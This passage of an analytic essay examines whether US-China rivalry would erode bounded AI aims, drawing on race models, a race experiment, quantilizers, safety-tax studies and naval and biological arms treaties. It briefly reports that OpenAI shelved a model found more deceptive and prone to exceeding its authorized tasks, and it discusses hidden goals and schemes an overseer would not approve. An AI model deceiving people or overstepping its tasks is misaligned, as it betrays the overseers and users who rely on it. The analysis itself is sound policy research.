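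But Chinese officials who ask for "secure and controllable" technology often mean technology that no foreign government can cut off or use for spying. A Huawei chip is controllable in this sense whatever software runs on it, so rewarding developers for using such chips doesn't limit what their models do.

Even a demand for human control may exclude very little. In 2018 China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them partly as weapons that cannot be stopped once started. A weapon that could be switched off would fall outside that definition, whatever it did before someone switched it off.

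Two of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues describe suggest a practical interest in control. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won one for research on "bidirectional control" of a decision-making neural network. Beijing Jiaotong University won another for software to analyze uncertainty in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and an environment for verifying the results. Work on uncertainty could help a commander decide when to distrust a system. Neither contract's title mentions a limit on what the system aims for, and a title doesn't reveal what the researchers built.

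### Cheap limits and expensive ones

Share registers and contract notices record some of the pressures on developers, but not which goals developers train into their models. One can therefore only ask how a bounded design would do under those pressures, the strongest of which is probably the price war.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer charges 4 yuan for a task that costs it 0.8 yuan in computing, which leaves a margin of 3.2 yuan. A price war then cuts the price by 75 percent, to 1 yuan, and the margin falls to 0.2 yuan. A check for harmful side effects that raised the computing cost by 10 percent, or 0.08 yuan, would have taken 2.5 percent of the margin before the price war and would take 40 percent after it. The developer could then afford to spend very little on caution.

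Some bounds save money, though. A satisficing planner, which stops at the first plan that is good enough, might use 20 percent less computing than one that keeps searching. That would save 0.16 yuan and raise the new margin from 0.2 yuan to 0.36 yuan. Low prices and scarce chips could therefore favor satisficing planners in China if customers accepted the results, although such planners could still use harmful means.

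Open release makes any bound harder to keep. The House committees write that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Training away a limit on a model's aims might be just as cheap, and the developer could not restore the limit in copies people already had. A separate guardrail like the one planned for Scientist AI would be even easier to remove, because users running the predictor themselves could leave the guardrail out.

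## What race models and experiments show about few but hostile competitors

Frontier AI developers have few competitors, which should make it easier for them to be careful. But rivalry between their governments makes some of those competitors more hostile, which should have the opposite effect. Some mathematical models of technology races include both the number of competitors and their hostility, so we can use them to calculate how much hostility would cancel the benefit of having few competitors.

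### Teams, safety and enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

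A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the loss:

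se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) affect the risk only through their product, so doubling the enmity exactly cancels the benefit of halving the number of teams.

Armstrong and his coauthors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and found that weak teams take the most risks. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5 and only 0.2 if enmity is 1. The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas when μ = 1.

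| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages depend heavily on μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, so they are not forecasts. At μ = 2, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities run no risk, while five still have a 60 percent chance of disaster.

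Extra teams can even make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

### How bad a rival's win would be

Going by the table, two states with an enmity of 1 are slightly safer than five companies with an enmity of 0.5, or about equally safe if everyone knows all the capabilities. The states become more dangerous if the companies' enmity is below about 0.4, or below about 0.5 if all capabilities are known. So the states' greater hostility outweighs their smaller number only if companies mind losing to a rival less than about half as much as they mind a disaster.

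Many people who run AI companies may feel that way. A founder whose rival built a safe AI would lose money and status but could still benefit from the AI, so an enmity of 0.2 would be plausible. But a company that cared only about its own profits, and expected a rival's win to bankrupt it, would consider that win as bad as an AI disaster and have an enmity of 1. A government that expected a rival's win to end its rule might be no more hostile than that company. If Fearon is right that the loser of an AI contest between nuclear powers would survive, the government's enmity might be lower.

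Commercial competition can be enough to produce a reckless race, even without government involvement. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) to leave them worse off.

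Rivalry between states also adds foreign hostility to the competition that companies already face at home, rather than replacing the companies with two national teams. The model of Armstrong and his coauthors gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but it is easy to extend to pairs with different levels of enmity. A team that lowers its safety reduces each rival's chance of winning by the same amount, so its choice depends on its average enmity toward them.

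Suppose two countries have three companies each, with μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. If every company has an enmity of 0.4 toward every other, the risk is 58 percent. If rivalry between the countries then raises each company's enmity toward its three foreign rivals to 1, while its enmity toward its two domestic rivals stays at 0.4, the average enmity becomes 0.76 and the risk rises to 78 percent. If each government then merged its companies into one national project, leaving two teams with an enmity of 1, the risk would fall to 50 percent.

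Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, though they meant mergers that would also build trust. A merger ordered by a government to beat a rival could reduce trust. But in this example, even two fully hostile national projects are safer than six companies under both kinds of pressure, because neither project has to worry about a domestic rival finishing first.

### A state that wants to be ahead

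Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the race between states with a simpler formula:

U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

U is how secure the state considers itself, and ψ > 0 measures how much it minds the rival's strength. They argue that if alignment work slows capability growth, each state will cut alignment to the lowest level it can manage. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

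In this invented example, a state reaches a capability of 8 if it is careful about alignment and 10 if it does the minimum. The table shows the state's payoff for a low and a high value of ψ.

| What the two states do | ψ = 0.5 | ψ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4 | −8 |
| Both do the minimum | 5 | −10 |
| This state does the minimum, its rival is careful | 6 | −6 |
| This state is careful, its rival does the minimum | 3 | −12 |

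Doing the minimum adds 2 to a state's payoff whatever its rival does and for either value of ψ, so the strength of the rivalry doesn't affect the state's choice. Even a state with ψ = 0 would neglect alignment, because the formula gives it no reason to avoid an accident. With ψ = 2, the result is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states would be better off if both were careful. With ψ = 0.5, both get more when both do the minimum, so there is no dilemma unless we also count the harm from misaligned AI.

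In the model of Armstrong and his coauthors, enmity affects behavior because a team that speeds up may stop its rival from winning. In the ψ formula of Catalini and colleagues, a state that speeds up leaves its rival's capability unchanged. They build in the effect of rivalry by assuming that a state in a geopolitical contest values relative capability over safety. They reason that strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a prospective one. Some officials may well think this way, but the formula assumes that they do and doesn't test it. Catalini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to competing AI laboratories, so their formula gives no reason to think that states are more reckless than companies.

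The conclusion changes if safety does not slow capability. If the careful state in the example also reached 10, it would lose nothing by being careful, and any small reason to avoid accidents would be enough to justify care. If careful work raised its capability to 11, wanting to be ahead would lead it to do more alignment work.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems could hold back capability, because developers can't make good use of AI systems in research or deployment if they don't control them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also considers it plausible that alignment won't meaningfully reduce performance or increase the computing power needed. Developers would presumably adopt alignment measures of this kind whether or not they were in a race. Rivalry would then mainly threaten the measures that slowed a developer down.

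### When both sides fear a disaster

A state that fears a disaster may hold back without any agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. The firms risk disaster only while the more advanced one is ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

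The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation where neither firm gains by changing course), and the firms keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects from the other.

To put a rough number on "high", suppose that profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race and by 10 percent if both keep to the pace of safety research. Two rational firms that care only about profit would then rather race together than slow down together, unless racing carried a risk of disaster of about 10 percent a year or more.

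*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two states that can either race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they consider the catastrophe only moderately bad, but pause if they consider it bad enough compared with the prize. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are nearly level.

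In both models, having few players helps because each can see that its own speed affects whether everyone survives. Their beliefs about the danger can then matter more than their dislike of each other. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that did so would behave like the low-danger firms even if the real danger were high.

### What rivals know about each other

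Knowledge increases the danger in much of the table above. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on an assumption. In the model of Armstrong and his coauthors, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and his coauthors let luck play a part. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the state wins with probability

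exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 95 percent if m is 30. A decisive race gives states more reason to cut corners, since a small gain in speed is then very likely to bring victory.

Learning each other's capabilities can lead two states to relax if they find they are far apart, or to cut corners to get ahead if they find they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with an enmity of 0.9, open information was safer than secrecy when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6.

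The value of openness between the United States and China therefore depends on whether AI development has a finish line. If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads are temporary, the race isn't very decisive, and it would be safer for each side to know what the other has. But if a small lead in superintelligence could settle the contest, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the same knowledge could make both governments more reckless.

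Emery-Xu and his coauthors describe historical cases of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information would have calmed the Americans. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States rushed its own program and launched one four months later. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

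Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so it has more reason to break a shared pace. In the model by Emery-Xu and his coauthors, states choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to anything. Real companies and governments can change their plans as they learn more, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to whether restraint will last.

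Emery-Xu and his coauthors also consider a case where both states test the technology, so the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This fits AI better than a race in which only the winner's system matters. Each state then takes fewer precautions because it partly relies on the other's. If neither state knows either side's capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and the two contribute equally to overall safety, the level of safety they choose can fall by as much as 45 percent.

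### An experiment with paired players

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

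Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. A player who chose it earned 2.4 points if the other player chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the other player also chose Safe and 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone farthest won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

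Each Unsafe choice added to a player's risk of a setback, which could wipe out the earnings of a player who won or tied. The maximum risk, for someone who chose Unsafe every time, was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Even in the 90 percent group, choosing Unsafe could be tempting. If two players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 points. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points.

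Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Their general willingness to take risks, which a separate task measured, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the test statistics and the discussion agree on this one.)

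The results about rivalry come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high when the two players were level and the one deciding had just chosen Safe. At those odds, a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe would become about 65 percent. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

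The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.11). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

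Part of the difficulty is that choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so reckless players tend to be leaders. This could hide a real tendency for players to take risks when they fall behind. An experiment could avoid this problem by giving a head start to a randomly chosen player.

The experiment can't settle whether few hostile competitors are more dangerous than many friendly ones, because every race had two players and the researchers never varied how much a player would mind the other's win. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so a government whose risks endanger everyone might behave better or worse than these players did. The result most relevant to states is probably that people copy a rival's recklessness, because two governments that each believe the other is cutting corners could both start doing so.

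### The leader and the follower

Most of these models predict that a leader and a follower will behave differently. American companies are somewhat ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would be the leader and China the follower.

Emery-Xu and his coauthors find that if a race is very decisive and both sides know each other's capabilities, the follower is always less careful than the leader. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the follower 0.3. Raising enmity to 0.9 lowers these to 0.33 and 0.03. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops as fast as it can, while the leader stops some distance beyond what is safe and waits. The experiment gives some support to the idea that falling behind makes people take risks.

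*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, makes a more qualified prediction. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids risky technology unless it catches up. A follower that is highly hostile and close behind cuts corners, and the race becomes safer when it catches up because it no longer needs to take that risk.

Although the United States leads, its government seems to be in more of a hurry than China's. It has dropped safety reporting and pressed its military for speed, while the Chinese government has kept security assessments and reportedly delayed DeepSeek by favoring Huawei's chips.

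One explanation is that American officials don't feel far enough ahead to relax. In Armstrong and his coauthors' model, a leader with a lead close to zero takes almost no precautions, and Roussel and his coauthors find the strongest pressure to race when the two sides are nearly level. Another is that China isn't hostile enough, or doesn't believe enough in superintelligence, to take the risks that a determined follower would. Chinese officials may also care more about control at home than about catching up. The models allow for all of these explanations, so the two governments' behavior so far is weak evidence for which model is best.

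Anthropic can be slightly ahead of OpenAI, well ahead of a Chinese developer, and behind both on some tasks. If leaders relax and followers take risks, Anthropic's behavior depends on which competitor its managers are watching.

### From safety effort to bounded aims

These models all concern precautions in general, and none includes a system's aims. A bounded aim counts as a precaution in them only if it slows its developer, and how much bounded aims slow a developer is a separate question. If a bound doesn't slow a team at all, the team can add it without lowering its score, and neither the number of rivals nor their enmity gives the team a reason to leave it out.

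For a bound with a small cost, the first model needs only one change. Suppose that a full unit of safety lowers a team's score by c instead of by 1. If no team knows any capabilities, the safety that teams choose becomes

s = μ/(cen)

up to a maximum of 1. The cost of safety now multiplies the enmity and the number of teams. If μ = 1 and safety costs half as much as before, the risk for two fully hostile teams falls from 50 percent to zero, and the risk for five falls from 80 percent to 60. Halving the cost of a safe design would therefore do as much good as halving the hostility between the countries, and engineers may find it easier than diplomats would.

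The formula also leaves no room for slack, since its teams cut corners whenever this raises their expected payoff, even slightly.

Governments fit the race models less well than companies do, because they are not single players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as one between two identical players. It describes this as consistent with the rivalry between the United States and China, but notes that private companies and smaller states may also take part. A single level of enmity can't describe both the Pentagon, which wanted speed, and the NSA, which reportedly wanted a pause in some research. Neither trains the leading AI models, so both have to pursue their aims through companies that are also racing each other.

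## What bounded aims cost, and whether rival states can agree on limits

Rivalry gives a government a reason to drop bounded aims for its AI only if the bounds hold it back in the competition. Even then, two governments could keep the bounds if both accepted being held back and each could tell whether the other was cheating. Researchers have calculated or measured some of the drawbacks of making AI safer, but few of their measurements concern a system's aims. The evidence on whether rival states can agree on limits comes mostly from efforts to limit older weapons.

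### What a quantilizer gives up

The quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the actions a trusted human might take, is the bounded design whose cost is easiest to calculate. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the value of an action into the score the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. Suppose the hidden part is always a loss, such as the damage from a market crash, and that the human's own actions carry an average hidden loss of k. The quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the human does, so its average hidden loss can't exceed k/q. Its guaranteed performance is therefore

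average score of the top fraction q − k/q

In an invented example, the scores of the human's actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 0.5. The actions in the top fraction q then have an average score of 100 − 50q.

| q | Average score | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
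| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | about −400 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.1, where the quantilizer scores 5 points less than a maximizer. A government that looked only at scores would push q toward zero, gaining less than 5 points and losing nearly all the protection. The quantilizer gives up more points if the human is less careful. With k = 8, the best q is 0.4 and the average score falls to 80.

The bound sacrifices more when the best plans are rare than when scores are spread evenly. Suppose the human would choose a brilliant plan worth 10,000 points once in a million times. A maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most once in 100,000 times. The limit of 1/q applies to rare triumphs as much as to rare disasters, and a quantilizer never chooses a plan the human would never consider. This is a serious disadvantage if states are competing for discoveries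 that nobody has thought of yet.

The protection also depends on the task. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey shows that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when hidden losses can be arbitrarily large but hidden gains are limited. If both can be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation offers any guarantee. Carey considers this second assumption right for fully general, autonomous tasks, because an action may have complicated effects far in the future. Planning a whole military campaign is probably such a task.

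A bound can also improve results. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores, and they outperformed the maximizer on all three. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the agents were scored on how far it leaned, and the maximizer made it lean until it fell over. On the other two tasks, plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers. The experiments were small, with five runs per quantilizer, but they suggest that bounds reduce performance least when buyers are bad at specifying what they want.

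### Agents and tools

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen expects limits on autonomy to be a much greater disadvantage. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares tools, which give people information but leave them to act on it, with agents, which act on their own. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed building powerful AI as a tool, giving the example of Google Maps, which ranks possible routes but leaves the driving to the user.

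Branwen argues that people slow machines down. If a person takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the firm's speed. People can also make the results worse. Teams of a human and a chess program used to benefit from the human's judgment, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes.

Branwen thinks agents' more important advantage is that they learn better, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it should never do worse than one. Branwen acknowledges that this argument assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The argument also doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is.

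An agent with a bounded aim can keep many of these advantages. The hypothetical fuel planner that stops at 380 tonnes could send out the trucks without asking anybody. Branwen's argument counts heavily against bounds that require a person's approval, but much less against bounds that stop the agent at a set level or deadline.

Scientist AI is more exposed to the objection, because its predictor is designed not to be an agent. Bengio and colleagues (2026) answer it by separating the system that acts from the component that has to be honest. Ordinary code around the predictor can search databases, run programs and take other actions, while the predictor estimates the harm each step might do. A person doesn't have to approve every step, so the system needn't be slow. The code may use a tool only to improve the answer to the current question. Any learned component that chooses the tools must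 be rewarded for accuracy and never for later effects in the world.

This reply also preserves some of the learning advantage, since the system can still look for useful data. But it rules out training the predictor on the results of its own actions, which is how developers now teach many agents to complete long tasks. Bengio and colleagues accept this restriction because such training would bring back the pressure toward hidden goals. Their paper doesn't cover the design of a full agent, and its accuracy guarantees hold only with enough data and computing power. Nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI system could keep up with an agent trained by reward.

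*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio directs research, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety." That may be true of predictions, but states also compete over what their systems can do beyond predicting, such as repairing a power grid after a cyberattack.

Bounded aims might be less of a disadvantage in research. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a predictor could help design experiments by estimating their results, so scientists wouldn't need agents trained by reward. The predictor could also check the actions another company's agent proposes, though this would take extra computing and block some harmless actions by mistake.

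### Measurements of the safety tax

Safety training can make a model less capable, and researchers call this loss a safety tax. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large loss in a reasoning model. Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4 percent on mathematics and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of harmful questions. After training on 1,000 examples of short, direct refusals, it gave harmful answers to only 0.8 percent of those questions, but its test average fell to 32.5 percent. Training on examples with longer reasoning instead reduced the average only to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8 percent of the questions.

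By late 2026 researchers had found ways to avoid most of this loss. At each training step, the method in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the change that would make a model safer with the change that would make it reason better, and removes any part of the safety change that conflicts with the other. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from an average of 65.5 to 64.8 on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93. A model twice that size rose from 73.4 to 73.8 on the capability tests and from 66 to 94 on safety.

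The smaller model got worse in ways these averages don't show. It lost 6 points on one of its two coding tests, and it seems to have become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested two versions on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The version whose safety scores match those of the 7-billion-parameter model refused 47.7 percent of them. Further training reduced this to 22.3 percent, but the original model had refused only 4.7 percent. The Pentagon, which reportedly wanted minimal refusal rates, would count this as a loss of capability, although the reasoning tests don't measure it.

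Other recent work also suggests that the tax depends on the method. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, meaning that alignment training can improve capability. It also points out that test scores leave out the computing time spent on evaluation, which was 45 to 71 percent of the total in its experiments on models of 3 billion parameters and up. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

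*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial documents to a model's initial training text and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are simple and barely reduce capability. If so, competition may favor some safety methods over others, as well as discourage their use overall.

Almost all of this work concerns how a model answers, so it provides little evidence about how much performance an agent loses when its aims are bounded. *MONA* (2025) comes closer, because it limits how far ahead training teaches an agent to plan. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each step, plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step will help later. This removes the incentive to learn a scheme that succeeds only several steps later and that the overseer wouldn't approve, but it also removes the incentive to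 learn a good plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer, such as sacrificing a chess piece to win the game ten moves later. How much performance the agent loses therefore depends on the overseer's foresight.

The largest estimate of the growth lost by limiting AI's autonomy comes from an economic model in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report. It compares a "Tool World," where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World," where it can replace them. Annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World on average, and 2.6 points higher at the median. By 2045, the Agent World economy is on average three to four times as large as the Tool World economy. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, so the larger figure probably reflects a few simulations with explosive growth.

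A government that believed these numbers would be very reluctant to limit itself to tools. But Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment in Agent World, and that the size of the human population limits Tool World. The result follows largely from the second assumption. Agents with bounded aims could still replace workers, so Sytsma's figures don't measure what a state would lose by bounding its agents' aims.

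### How much of a lead safety would use up

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to compare the cost of safety with the American lead. He starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers worth one to two years. He then looks at safety laws, which mainly require developers to test their models, publish their safety policies and protect whistleblowers.

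Alexander guesses that the tests would cost OpenAI about $25 million, or about 0.1 percent of the at least $25 billion needed to train its next major model. People at AI companies told him that 1 percent was more realistic once he included staff, complexity and delay. He adds another percent for future demands such as outside audits. If training costs 2 percent more, the tenfold lead becomes a 9.8-fold lead. That is a loss of three to six days by his conversion, assuming that each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time.

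Alexander's conclusion holds even if his estimates are fairly far off. He concedes that a rule might raise costs by 10 percent instead of 1, and that there might be ten such rules. Together they would multiply costs by about 2.6, leaving a 3.9-fold lead and using up five to ten months. That would matter in a close race, but the current laws require far less.

Alexander's estimate leaves out more when it comes to time. Amodei said Anthropic had put off training its next model for six weeks, which is seven to thirteen times as long as the delay Alexander's 2 percent implies. A company can't always make up that time with more chips, because some safety work has to finish before training starts.

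The size of the lead is also uncertain. Alexander himself warns that selling advanced chips to China could shrink it to about twofold, and the American government has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200. If a bounded design needed twice as much computing power to get the same results, using it would cut a tenfold lead to fivefold and eliminate a twofold lead.

Bounded aims could also be the greatest disadvantage in applications, the stage Alexander examined least. An agent that stops at a deadline, or waits for an officer to approve its next plan, is slower in use, even if it was cheap to train. Alexander expects China to compete mainly at this stage, by putting slightly worse models to work in factories, drones and robots. He thinks safety rules barely affect it, which is probably true of a law that requires testing before release, but not of bounded aims.

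### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI recently delayed a release for safety reasons. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

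The delay was at most about two months, but that is a substantial part of the lead one American developer usually has over another. OpenAI evidently expected to survive it, and was also in a good position to wait because its earlier Astra model had impressed customers during the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so this delay may not have been the only one.

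It's less clear that OpenAI gave up profit by waiting. Businesses have good reasons to avoid an agent that lies to them or does things nobody asked for, and one public accident could have cost OpenAI more than the missed sales. If so, the market was selecting for models that stay within their tasks, which is encouraging for limits on scope but isn't evidence of slack. Some slack seems likely anyway, because alignment tests look for rare behavior that customers might not have noticed for months.

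A delay also ends when the next model comes out, whereas a bound that makes models less capable is a disadvantage in every release. OpenAI's decision is therefore better evidence about whether a leading developer can wait than about whether it could keep selling a weaker design.

### Battleships and germs

If adopting a bound alone would put a country at too great a disadvantage, rivals might still adopt it together. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a fairly successful bargain of this kind. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and mostly stopped building new ones for a decade. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

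The treaty had no inspectors. Governments had to report the size of their new ships, and foreign naval attachés and newspapers could check much of the rest, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The limits on the number of battleships held while the treaty lasted, but the limits on individual ships were harder to check. Cruisers were limited to 10,000 tons each, and when the Italian cruiser Gorizia came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British reportedly discovered that it was well over the limit.

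Verification didn't keep Japan in the treaty. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. It then built the battleship Yamato behind screens, and American intelligence apparently didn't learn the true size of the ship's 18-inch guns until after the war. Even in a shipyard, foreigners could count ships more easily than they could tell what each one could do.

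The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had much weaker verification and a worse result. It bans developing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory's purpose often decides whether its work is legal. Members can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons program through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

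In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

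The two treaties differed in the weapons they covered as well as in verification. Battleships were extremely expensive, so the naval limits saved every government money, and a country that broke them would have needed years to build a larger fleet. A biological program was comparatively cheap and easy to hide. Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist who left for the United States, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were still making such weapons too. The treaty provided no inspections that could have corrected that belief.

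### Proposals for shared limits in 2026

The United States and China haven't announced any binding limit on frontier AI. In July 2026 they were preparing an official dialogue on the subject. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, saw these preparations more as a sign that the rivalry was changing than that tensions were easing, because both governments were also tightening their control of frontier AI.

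Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that the United States and China could cooperate on shared dangers while still competing. They think China will eventually get very powerful AI whatever the United States does about chips, so Americans have an interest in how carefully China builds it. They recommend reassuring Beijing that the United States doesn't mean to use AI to undermine its rule, because a frightened Chinese government might cut corners on safety or merge its developers into a national champion.

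Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, but neither power did. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

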